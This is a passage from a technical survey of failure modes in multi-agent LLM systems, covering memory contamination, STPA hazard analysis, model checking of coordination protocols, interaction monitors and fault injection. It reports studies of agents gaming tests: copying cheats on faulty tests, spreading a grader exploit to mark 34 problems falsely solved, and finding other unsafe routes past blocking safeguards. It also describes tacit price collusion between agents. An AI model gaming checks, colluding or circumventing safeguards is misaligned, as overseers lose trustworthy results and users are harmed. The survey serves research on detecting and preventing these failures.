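Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they gave warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The planted cheater's six neighbours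 made up only about 3% of the agents under study, so some agents must also have started cheating on their own.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An agent like this has a *β* of zero for the cheat, so it would not pass the cheat on to other agents. Vaid warns against ranking models on this result, because another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

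Every agent that cheated broke its own instructions, so this is not an emergent failure in the compositional sense. Even so, testing agents one at a time would have badly underestimated the problem. The experiments may not reflect how often the problem occurs in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task had a faulty test.

At least one large outbreak of cheating began without a planted exploit. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure.

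Vaid's agents sometimes carried the habit over to new problems. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% cheated on the second, even though the second problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The habit seemed to depend on the earlier conversation remaining in context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.

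## Errors that persist in shared context and memory

When a new agent takes over with only its predecessor's notes, a habit of cheating may fade, but a false claim can survive because notes are meant to pass claims on.

A note in a shared memory store can reach any later agent whose search matches it, including agents created after the note was written, whereas a message goes to particular recipients and its effect usually ends with their conversation. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues warn in *Remembering More, Risking More* that memory from earlier tasks can affect behaviour on later, unrelated ones. Correcting the agents that believe a false note is not enough, because new agents will still retrieve it from the store.

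Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives an example that shows how the cycle works:

1. A person tells an agent that someone said Alice was promoted this morning, and the agent sends the remark to its memory.
2. The memory software shortens it to a dated statement that Alice is now an administrator. The source and the doubt have disappeared.
3. A later agent looks up Alice's permissions, and the software returns the statement as a fact.
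4. That agent gives Alice access she should not have.

If the second agent also saves a note about Alice's new access, a third agent will find two records that seem to confirm each other. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, in which agents store early errors as assumptions that later look like corroboration. The second agent holds what He and Yu call a poisoned belief. Unlike a stale read, it can't be fixed by reading the record again. Attackers can also plant false memories, but this cycle can happen without an attacker.

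### How hearsay becomes fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. Early in each conversation, somebody correctly mentioned that Alice was an administrator, but she later lost her administrator rights. When the conversation included this change, both products updated their records, and an access-control agent granted no improper requests. When the change was left out, both products kept a confident statement about her promotion with no sign that it was out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

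Kwon also put the false claim directly into the prompts of five models, varying the wording. When the prompt stated the claim flatly, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it said Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Attributing the flat assertion to a user made little difference for four of the five models. The models therefore responded mainly to how confident the claim sounded, which the memory software had changed.

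Warning the agent about its memory worked poorly. A label saying the memory was unverified cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no effect with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but made every model escalate every request, even when the memory was right. Giving the agent a staff directory to check worked much better, and the three models tested this way made no mistakes. However, the directory was always correct, and the scenarios were few and hand-built.

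How often memory software loses a claim's source or the uncertainty about it depends on the text it processes. In Kwon's labelled examples for *FACTWASH*, this loss accounted for 55% of the bad memories from conversations full of hearsay and 7% of those from business email. Kwon's next paper wrongly describes these figures as shares of all memories.

Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tests a simple remedy: storing a claim's source and degree of certainty in labelled fields instead of in brackets after the claim. Kwon wrote 60 claims both ways and had a model compress each one, along with seven other notes, into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of cases with labels and 14% without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. Labels are therefore worth using, but the models still often dropped the doubt under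 this much compression.

### Summaries that pass the filter

Memory can also preserve a tone that a filter no longer detects. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of online discussions among GPT-4o mini agents. The discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent was instructed to be hostile or constructive. Each later agent read a running summary and the message it was answering. A classifier scored the toxicity of every text from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

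Every summary scored below the threshold, so a filter on the memory would have let them all through. Yet later agents' replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. Some of this difference came from the messages the agents were answering, but a gap of 0.097 remained when they could see only the summary.

Rewriting the finished summaries reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.086, while removing toxic text from messages before the software summarised them reduced it to 0.0004. Filtering the messages first had an advantage, because it also cleaned the messages that agents answered directly. The gap also varies by model, and with Llama 3.1 8B it was only 0.015 without any protection.

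### Correct experience, faulty lessons

An agent can spoil its memory even if everything it learns from is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model then wrote general lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, revising the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds, it could solve only 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

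Each revision can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or merge lessons from puzzles that have little in common. The next revision starts from the damaged version. Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline in newer models that managed their own memory. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still higher than without memory.

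The remedy is to keep the original records and summarise them only when there is a good reason. Agents that were free to do this were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise after every round. But the records keep growing and eventually no longer fit in a model's context.

### A store that an agent writes to itself

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's answers become its future evidence. Their store began with ten records about an invented fact, such as a figure for a company that does not exist. In the main test, nine of the ten had the same wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, software picked eight records at random, and a model used them to answer a question about the figure. The software then added the answer to the store and never deleted anything.

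Five small models completed 220 runs. Of these, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 ended mostly clean, and only 8 ended in between. The average share of false records hides this split, and only 8.2% of runs ended near it. For example, if eight out of ten stores end up 99% false and the other two end up 7% false, the average is about 81%, even though no store is close to that figure.

Two runs with Gemma 3 27B show how similar stores can end up with very different shares of false records. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run, the model gave the right answer anyway, and 7% of the records in the store were false at the end. In the other, it repeated the false figure, and more than 99% were false at the end, which was the maximum possible because the one true record could not disappear.

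Suppose a fraction *f* of the *n* records is false, and the agent's next answer is false with probability *g*. Adding that answer changes *f* by

(*g* − *f*) / (*n* + 1)

on average. The store therefore tends to get cleaner if the agent gives false answers less often than they appear in the store. Four of the five models met this condition at the start, yet many of their runs still ended mostly false. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the store's state after two steps already predicted the outcome. Chen and colleagues could not derive why the outcome settles so early.

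Test scores can also mislead, because a model can score poorly while its store still contains the truth. When 90% of the records were false, Phi-4 answered 23% of questions correctly on one attempt. Given eight attempts, each with a fresh selection of records, it answered 75% correctly at least once. The model could still find the truth, but not consistently. This applies only to stores that keep every record, because a store that deletes or summarises records can lose the truth permanently.

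### Is any level of contamination safe?

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) reports "no observed safe threshold" for biased memories. In the experiment, an evaluator with a preference for long answers picked the best of four answers to each question, and software stored the chosen answers as memories. A second agent then answered new questions with access to these memories. Liu measured how much its behaviour differed from that of an agent with neutral memories. On Liu's scale, the difference was 1.2 when 20% of the memories were biased and rose steadily to 9.7 when all of them were.

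Liu tested no level below 20%, so the experiment cannot show whether 5% or 1% would be safe. The effect appeared only in DeepSeek V4-Chat. It did not appear in the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro or in Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu tested Claude only once. A second bias, towards answers that cite authorities, had no effect in any of 15 controlled runs. Liu's curve for that bias comes from a single earlier run that nobody has reproduced. Liu acknowledges that a measurable change in behaviour is not necessarily harmful.

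Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the safe level of false records depends on how an agent searches its memory. When one record in ten was false at the start, 53% of runs ended mostly false if software picked records at random, compared with 3% if it ranked them by similarity to the question. Ranking returned the same records at almost every step, so the agent rarely saw a selection that was mostly false. But when nine records in ten were false, ranking raised the rate from 93% to 100%, because returning the same records also kept a mostly false memory from recovering.

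### Checking a claim before storing it

The remedies act at different points in the cycle.

| Remedy | What it does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Admission check | Compares a claim with its source before storing it | Takes extra time and rejects some true claims |
| Source tracking | Records where a claim came from and how certain it was | Makes records longer, and agents may ignore the labels |
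| Expiry | Removes or rechecks a claim after a set time | Discards true claims along with false ones |
| Retraction | Withdraws a false claim and whatever agents derived from it | Needs links between records and a review of each derived one |

Many memory systems filter what they store, but usually for relevance, novelty or recency. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) explains why such filters miss false claims. Suppose a document says that Alice graduated in 2012, but an agent records 2015. The wrong note is as relevant, new and recent as the right one would be, so a filter based only on these qualities gives both the same score and has to accept both or reject both.

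ConsistencyGate instead shows a model the claim and its source, and asks five times how strongly the source supports the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software stores the claim only if the average score is at least 0.7. To test this, Zhang and Li deliberately made half the memory false, using 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-32B. The answer score, F1, measures how much the agent's answers overlap with the correct ones, with a maximum of 1.

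| What the software stored | False share of memory | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 50% | 0.474 |
| A random 60% of claims | 49.3% | 0.443 |
| Claims that passed the check | 1.2% | 0.840 |

The random selection shows that a smaller memory alone does not improve the answers. But the 50% figure was chosen, so the experiment does not show how common false memories are. The false claims were also unusually easy to spot, and some included an explicit contradiction.

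In tests based on real conversations, the check reduced the share of false claims only to 34% in one set and 37% in the other. It also rejected 42% of the true claims in the first set, where people often implied facts without stating them, and 7% in the second. Checking a claim took about a third of a second. A version that asks only once took less than a tenth of that time but worked less well on long conversations.

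Kwon's tool, FACTWASH, looks for lost doubts and sources by comparing words, without calling a model. This works well for negation, because English has few ways to say "not". Its word lists found 94% of the negations in text from other researchers, but only 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions. In a separate comparison, also asking a model to look for these raised the share found by 15 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the tool's warnings were false alarms, so Kwon recommends reviewing flagged memories instead of blocking them automatically.

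A check on what enters shared memory must compare claims with their sources, not with the existing records. Chen and colleagues tested a check that accepted whichever answer agreed with most of the existing records. When most of the records were already false, it let in more false answers and rejected corrections, leaving almost all the records false.

Even a claim that matches its source can mislead another agent. Suppose the sales team defines an active customer as one who ordered in the past year, and its agent saves this definition to the company's shared memory. The finance team counts only customers who ordered in the past 90 days, but its agent uses the sales definition and reports too many active customers. The failure is emergent if each agent's specification asks only for accurate notes and correct calculations from them. Recording which team the definition belongs to could prevent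 the mistake.

### When a false claim is already in the store

In Chen and colleagues' tests, labeling records with their source made agents more accurate only when the label was a good guide to whether the records were true. Labels are still necessary for deciding whether two records are independent evidence and for finding everything that depends on a false record.

Adding verified records can dilute the false ones, but it works best early. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the agent's 150 answers with correct ones. When these came first, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last, and 47% without them. A true record makes up a larger share of a small store, so a team that can do only a limited number of human checks should do many of them while the store is new.

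Expiry limits how long an error can do harm and keeps the store small enough for corrections to matter. Choosing the time limit is difficult because a person's access rights can change tomorrow while their date of birth never will, so a single limit will be wrong for many records. A claim derived from a record can also remain in the store after that record expires. If the record of Alice's promotion expires after 30 days, but an agent uses it on day 29 to list her among the administrators, the new list starts its own 30 days.

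Retraction deals with this by also removing or recalculating the records derived from a withdrawn claim. Records with independent support can stay. In He and Yu's simulation, described earlier, this kind of repair prevented most of the repeated faults. But the work can grow quickly. If each record leads to two others, four generations produce 30 derived records to review. The software also has to show a person which emails, payments and other outside actions relied on the claim.

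Few systems seem able to undo errors in memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research focuses far more on storing and retrieving information than on repairing or removing it. The survey describes rollback as the rarest capability. Deleting a record may only keep it out of search results, while its content survives in a summary that an agent wrote earlier.

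## Analysing a design before it runs

Once agents have acted on a false record, undoing the damage is slow and often incomplete, so it is worth looking for such problems while a system is still being designed. Safety engineers have done this since the 1950s, but many of their methods examine one component at a time.

### What component checks miss

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists a system's components, writes down how each can fail and works out the consequences. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods assume that accidents begin with something failing.

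The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident in which no component failed. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took these cars on a ferry with the engines off, the ferry's movement triggered the devices. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars. Because the devices worked as designed, this was not the kind of problem an FMEA of the device would have looked for.

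According to Leveson and Thomas, studying components separately is safe only under four assumptions:

- The components operate independently.
- Each behaves the same alone as it does in the system.
- There are no feedback loops.
- Engineers can examine interactions in pairs and then combine the results.

Agent teams can violate all four. Agents act on each other's outputs, and a model's answer depends on whatever else is in its context. Retry storms are feedback loops. Rushby's three components, described at the start of this report, show why checking components in pairs is not enough.

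### Four kinds of unsafe control action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is anything that directs something else, such as a manager, an agent or a thermostat. The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as an outage. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
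2. They draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what feedback comes back. Every controller acts on a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls.
3. They go through each control action and look for situations in which it would cause a hazard.
4. They work out why a controller might take that action, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

In the third step, the analysts consider whether a controller might fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. The last category applies only to actions that have a duration, such as braking. Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete.

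### A server change and its approval

A hypothetical online shop has four servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. One agent proposes changes to the servers, a second agent, the reviewer, approves or rejects them, and ordinary software applies the approved ones. The loss to prevent is an outage, and the hazard is that the running servers have less capacity than the traffic requires. The table covers one control action, the reviewer's approval.

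| Kind | When the approval is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Missing | The reviewer does not approve an extra server while traffic exceeds capacity |
| Wrong | The reviewer approves removing a server when the other three cannot carry the traffic |
| Mistimed or out of order | The reviewer approves removing an old server before its replacement is running |
| Wrong duration | This cannot happen with a single yes or no. If approval opens write access, the access could end halfway through an update or stay open afterwards |

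The fourth step is to work out how a sensible reviewer could give the wrong approval. Suppose traffic is 250 requests a second when the first agent proposes removing a server. The remaining three can handle 300, so the proposal is sound. The reviewer is told to check that the remaining servers can carry the traffic stated in the proposal. It does this and approves the change ten minutes later, when traffic has risen to 330. Both agents followed their instructions, but the shop is now overloaded. An FMEA might have listed a reviewer crash or arithmetic error, but neither caused this overload.

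The control structure makes the gap easier to see. The servers send traffic figures to the proposing agent but no feedback to the reviewer, whose process model comes entirely from the proposal.

The shop can also become overloaded while traffic stays at 250. Two proposals might each remove a different server. Either one alone would leave enough capacity, but together they would reduce capacity to 200. In this case, the reviewer lacks feedback about changes that it has approved but the software has not yet applied.

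Both problems mean that, immediately before removing a server, the software must read the current traffic and count any other removals under way. The analysts should keep the unsafe approvals on their list even after adding this check. Leveson and Thomas stress that STPA is a worst-case method, and a safeguard may itself fail.

### What the analysis costs and how far to trust it

Leveson and Thomas, who are proponents of STPA, report that in many comparisons it found every scenario the older methods found and many others, and cost much less. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, call STPA labour-intensive and unsuited to rapid software development. The two assessments are compatible because most software teams do no hazard analysis, so even a less expensive method adds work.

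Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to speed up an analysis of an app that recommends hiking trails. From 145 losses, the model generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and the researchers merged these into 50. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards if there are more than about ten. The model makes candidate hazards much cheaper to produce, but people still have to decide which ones matter. AI-assisted safety tools can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies cases such as a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors.

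Different analysts may also get different results. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a generic AI company, and they present their findings as one defensible analysis among several. Using one method, which looks for gaps in published plans, they found a role with authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. Real companies may give someone that authority internally without publishing it. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that a valid order to intervene is useless if monitoring is too slow. A 30-minute delay, for example, gives a fast agent plenty of time to make further changes.

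### Six failure modes inside one organisation

Analysts can supplement STPA with a list of problems known to affect agent teams. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, lists six such problems for agents controlled by a single organisation. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

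| Failure mode | What happens | Example with the server team |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads and other agents reinforce it | A misread traffic figure enters the proposal, the approval and the next day's plan |
| Communication failure | Agents misinterpret messages, lose information or talk in circles | "Remove server 3 after midnight" becomes "remove server 3" |
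| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | Both agents misread the same chart |
| Conformity bias | Agents endorse each other's errors instead of judging independently | The reviewer drops a correct objection when the proposer insists |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do | The proposer assumes that the reviewer will check current traffic |
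| Mixed motives | Agents pursue separate goals and produce a worse joint result | One agent removes servers to save money and another adds them for speed |

A single incident can fit several rows. Reid and colleagues recount a public experiment in which an agent hallucinated a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed and been corrupted, and the whole group began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. This was a cascade, and the agents' agreement probably helped sustain it.

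The 2025 report recommends estimating how likely each failure mode is by testing in stages, each exposing the organisation to slightly more potential harm. The server team might start with simulated servers, then let the agents review live traffic without applying their decisions, and finally let them change a single server. At each stage, the testers can combine simulations, records of real behaviour, comparisons with a baseline and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail.

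The central concern is validity, which includes whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and predicts what will happen in real use. For instance, a simulation with constant traffic could run a thousand times without revealing the late-approval problem. Reid and colleagues therefore look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. They leave the organisation to judge how severe each failure is, because severity depends on what the agents are used for.

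### When agents belong to different organisations

Now suppose that the proposing agent belongs to the shop and the reviewing agent belongs to a hosting company. The approval can still arrive too late, but neither company can inspect both agents or rewrite both sets of instructions. The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues adds the question of who is able to act on a risk, and sorts systems into three tiers:

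- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

Each tier keeps the risks of the one before and adds others. Under federated governance, agents may serve people with conflicting interests. For example, two companies' pricing agents could each learn to match the other's increases, keeping prices high without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Each company's records would show only an agent responding to the market. Detecting the pattern requires records from both companies, so Reid and colleagues propose that the shared rules require members to pool monitoring data. They also propose circuit breakers to stop suspicious activity.

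In an open environment, an agent may not know who controls the agent it is dealing with. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers several identities that vouch for each other, which gives them all a good reputation. An organisation can respond by limiting its own agent to a few tools and narrow goals, or by dealing only with agents that meet voluntary standards. The second option requires identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely available.

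The tiers show an STPA analyst which parts of the control structure the organisation can change. For example, the hosting company's reviewer needs current traffic figures from the shop's servers. Within one company, an engineer could add that feedback in an afternoon, but between two companies it may require a change to the contract.

### Checking every possible order of events

STPA depends on people to think of the dangerous scenarios. When they can state a requirement as a precise rule, software can search for violations instead. Model checking does this by exploring every reachable state of a formal model.

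Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, combine the two approaches. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason for the appointment in an email to colleagues. They used a form of STPA to derive two rules: an email must not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient, and each attendee must be sent one email for every change to an event.

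They then described the agent's tools in a modelling language called Alloy, whose software checked every possible run up to a fixed length. It quickly found runs that leaked private data, but found none once they added safeguards, which still let the agent reschedule meetings. The guarantee depends on correct labels, because the safeguards cannot protect an appointment that nobody has marked as private.

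A smaller example shows how the search works. Suppose a developer agent locks a code repository and then a build server, while a testing agent locks the build server and then the repository. Each agent releases both locks when it finishes. At any point, an agent is in one of four conditions: it holds nothing, holds its first lock, holds both locks, or has finished. Two agents give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The table shows which agents can act next in each combination.

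| | Tester holds nothing | Tester holds build server | Tester holds both | Tester has finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds nothing** | Either | Either | Tester | Developer |
| **Developer holds repository** | Either | **Nobody** | Impossible | Developer |
| **Developer holds both** | Developer | Impossible | Impossible | Developer |
| **Developer has finished** | Tester | Tester | Tester | Both finished |

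Three combinations are impossible because both agents would hold the same lock. The model checker starts at the top left, follows every possible next step and stops when it finds no new states. It reaches the other 13 and finds one in which nobody can act although the work is unfinished. It then reports the path to that state, called a counterexample:

1. Neither agent holds a lock.
2. The developer locks the repository.
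3. The tester locks the build server, and each agent now waits for the lock that the other holds.

If both agents have to lock the repository first, they can reach only 12 states, and at least one agent can act in each state unless both have finished.

Ordinary tests can easily miss such a deadlock. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found this same circular wait in a draft protocol for seven agents working on software. They ran the faulty draft nine times, and it never deadlocked.

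### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

TraceFix uses model checking to design the coordination for a whole team of agents. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments) reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and the channels they may use for messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to ordinary program code. Software translates these steps into TLA+, a formal language for concurrent systems, and a model checker called TLC looks for violations. If TLC finds one, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the steps.

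TLC checks that the agents cannot deadlock, that no two agents hold the same lock, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. These are all safety properties, so Khan's machine-checked results on shared state cover different errors.

Xia and colleagues tested 48 tasks, each with three to seven agents. Thirty passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs. Only four of the 16 hardest tasks passed on the first attempt, but all nine tasks that involved only locks did, including one with seven dining philosophers, probably because numbering the locks is a well-known solution.

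Messages between agents caused more problems. In one task, seven agents had to write a survey paper, and the data analyst was meant to stop after answering each researcher once. If a reviewer then asked a researcher for revisions, the researcher would ask the analyst for new figures and wait forever, which left the reviewer waiting for the researcher and the editor waiting for the reviewer. TLC found this failure after a sequence of 97 steps that a designer would be unlikely to think of. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

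The number of states can rise quickly with the number of agents. One family of tasks that used only locks had 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven, so each extra agent multiplied the number by about eight. At that rate, ten agents would have roughly a billion states. TLC finished every final check in under a minute, but some earlier attempts ran out of time. Simplifying the model or limiting the length of its message queues fixed this.

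### Why verified protocols still fail

A verified protocol is useful only if the agents follow it. Xia and colleagues put each agent's verified steps into its prompt and compared four ways of running the teams. They used two models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row.

| How the team ran | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
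|---|---|---|
| Verified steps in prompts, plus a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified steps in prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A chat room without locks or a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitor rejects any operation that is not on the original list, such as a message on an undeclared channel. The mediator is stricter and prevents agents from departing from the protocol at all. Runs with the mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but many ended with work unfinished because the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

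The four teams also differed in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of verification. Xia and colleagues measured that benefit in a separate test of 270 runs. Teams attempted 15 tasks under a verified protocol and under one that had failed verification, with the same monitor in both cases. Verification reduced deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised average completion from 72.6% to 82.1%.

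A rate of 14.1% seems high for protocols that a model checker has passed as free of deadlock. There are several possible reasons:

- **Agents can change the order of their steps.** An agent told to lock the repository first can still lock the build server first. The monitor allows this because the agent may use both locks. Xia and colleagues blame such changes for the deadlocks that remained in the main experiment.
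- **TLC did not check for livelock.** A reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, so a rule that every run must end would have ruled out reasonable protocols. The 14.1% nevertheless includes livelocks.
- **Some models were too simple.** When a check ran out of time, the repair could remove retries or branches from the model that the task still needed. Verification had mixed effects on these tasks.
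- **The search had limits.** By default, each channel could hold at most three messages. This was probably a minor cause, because raising the limit to five and seven revealed no new violations in the four tasks where the check finished.

Xia and colleagues suggest the monitor could also track which step each agent has reached and reject steps taken out of order. That would address the first cause directly. Judging by the mediator's results, such a monitor should still let agents recover when a tool fails.

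### Watching the pattern of interaction

TraceFix's monitor needs a protocol to check the agents against. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for teams that have no fixed roles or workflow. While the agents work, it builds a Dynamic Interaction Graph, with one node for each time an agent becomes active and one for each task or result an agent sends. Arrows link each task or result to the activity that produced it and the activity it triggered. The monitor then looks for seven patterns in the graph.

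| Pattern | What the graph shows |
|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits the final answer while work remains |
| Missing termination | All the work is done, but nobody submits an answer |
| Orphaned event | A task or result has no recipient |
| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent becomes active |
| Excessive rerouting | Agents keep passing a task on without doing it |
| Cross-lineage aggregation | An agent receives results from unrelated branches of the work |
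| Repeated solving | Two agents solve the same part of the task |

The monitor holds back each new message while it checks the graph. If it finds a problem, it can add a note to the message, redirect it or send a new one. An agent that submits too early, for example, gets its answer back with a list of unfinished tasks. Some patterns, such as combining results from separate branches, are only warning signs, since an agent may have good reason for them. The monitor uses a time limit to detect deadlocks, so it can mistake slow agents for stuck ones.

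Yang and colleagues tested ten settings with four or six agents, running each setting ten times. They measured error as the share of the work missing from the final answer plus the share done more than once. The monitor reduced the average error in nine settings, but the runs took longer in eight. In one difficult setting with six agents, the error fell from 0.85 to 0.57, and the average running time rose from 32.5 to 43.8. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact improvements are uncertain.

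In a single demonstration, a team of 20 agents produced a valid answer within 70 seconds with the monitor and no answer within 120 seconds without it. But the tasks were artificial. Agents split a workload into pieces, marked the pieces as processed and merged them, so the experiments measured whether the work was complete and required little judgment about its content.

### Rules that miss the point

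The monitor does not check what the messages mean, so it would treat the shop's late approval like any other. Model checking has a similar limit. TLC treats a reviewer's decision as a free choice between approving and rejecting, and checks that the team can continue safely after either. Nobody has to predict the language model's answer. But a team can follow a verified protocol and still approve a change that takes the shop offline. To rule that out, the designers would have to include traffic and capacity in the model being checked and add a rule about them.

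Writing the right rule is difficult too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Even a short rule such as "keep enough servers for the traffic" is ambiguous, because it could refer to traffic now or at the evening peak. A model checker can prove that a design satisfies either version, but it cannot determine which one the shop's owner meant.

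Enforcing a correct rule one action at a time may also leave the task unsafe. In the shop, for example, an agent forbidden to remove a server could instead reduce the number of requests each server accepts. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This result needs replication.

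## Testing by injecting faults

A design review can show where a team of agents is vulnerable, but testers have to run the system to find out how the agents react to a fault. Natural faults may be too rare to wait for, so in fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose, under controlled conditions, and observe its effects.

Engineers first applied the method to hardware, by interfering with electrical signals, and later to software, by altering programs and the data they exchange. Netflix applied it to a live service with a program called Chaos Monkey. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes how the program shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones automatically. This practice, known as chaos engineering, doesn't need a realistic copy of the production system, but real customers suffer if the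 system fails the test.

With agents, a basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a boundary at which to interfere, such as a model call, a tool call, a message or a memory.
2. Run the system on a fixed input without a fault.
3. Run it again on the same input with one fault.
4. Compare the two results and the two traces.

The table gives examples for the hypothetical online shop in the last section, where one agent proposes server changes and another reviews them.

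| Boundary | Injected fault | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The reviewer's model times out | Whether the software treats silence as approval |
| Tool call | The traffic tool reports on only two of the four servers | Whether the proposing agent notices the gap |
| Message | The approval arrives ten minutes late | Whether the software checks current traffic before acting |
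| Memory | A false note describes a fifth server | Whether the reviewer counts its capacity |

### Recording and injecting at the same points

Two traces are easier to compare if they have the same structure. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records operations and injects faults at the same points. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Developers mark the phases, agent steps, messages, tool calls and model calls in an existing system, and the tool records each one. It can also delay, drop or shorten a message, or make a tool or model call time out or return malformed output. The affected operation keeps its usual place in the trace and gains a label that identifies the fault.

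In the smallest example, a planner agent writes a plan and sends it to a coder agent. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed either the planner's model call or its message by one second, on 30 programming tasks with five runs each. The average run took 1.05 seconds longer when they delayed the model call and 1.3 seconds longer when they delayed the message.

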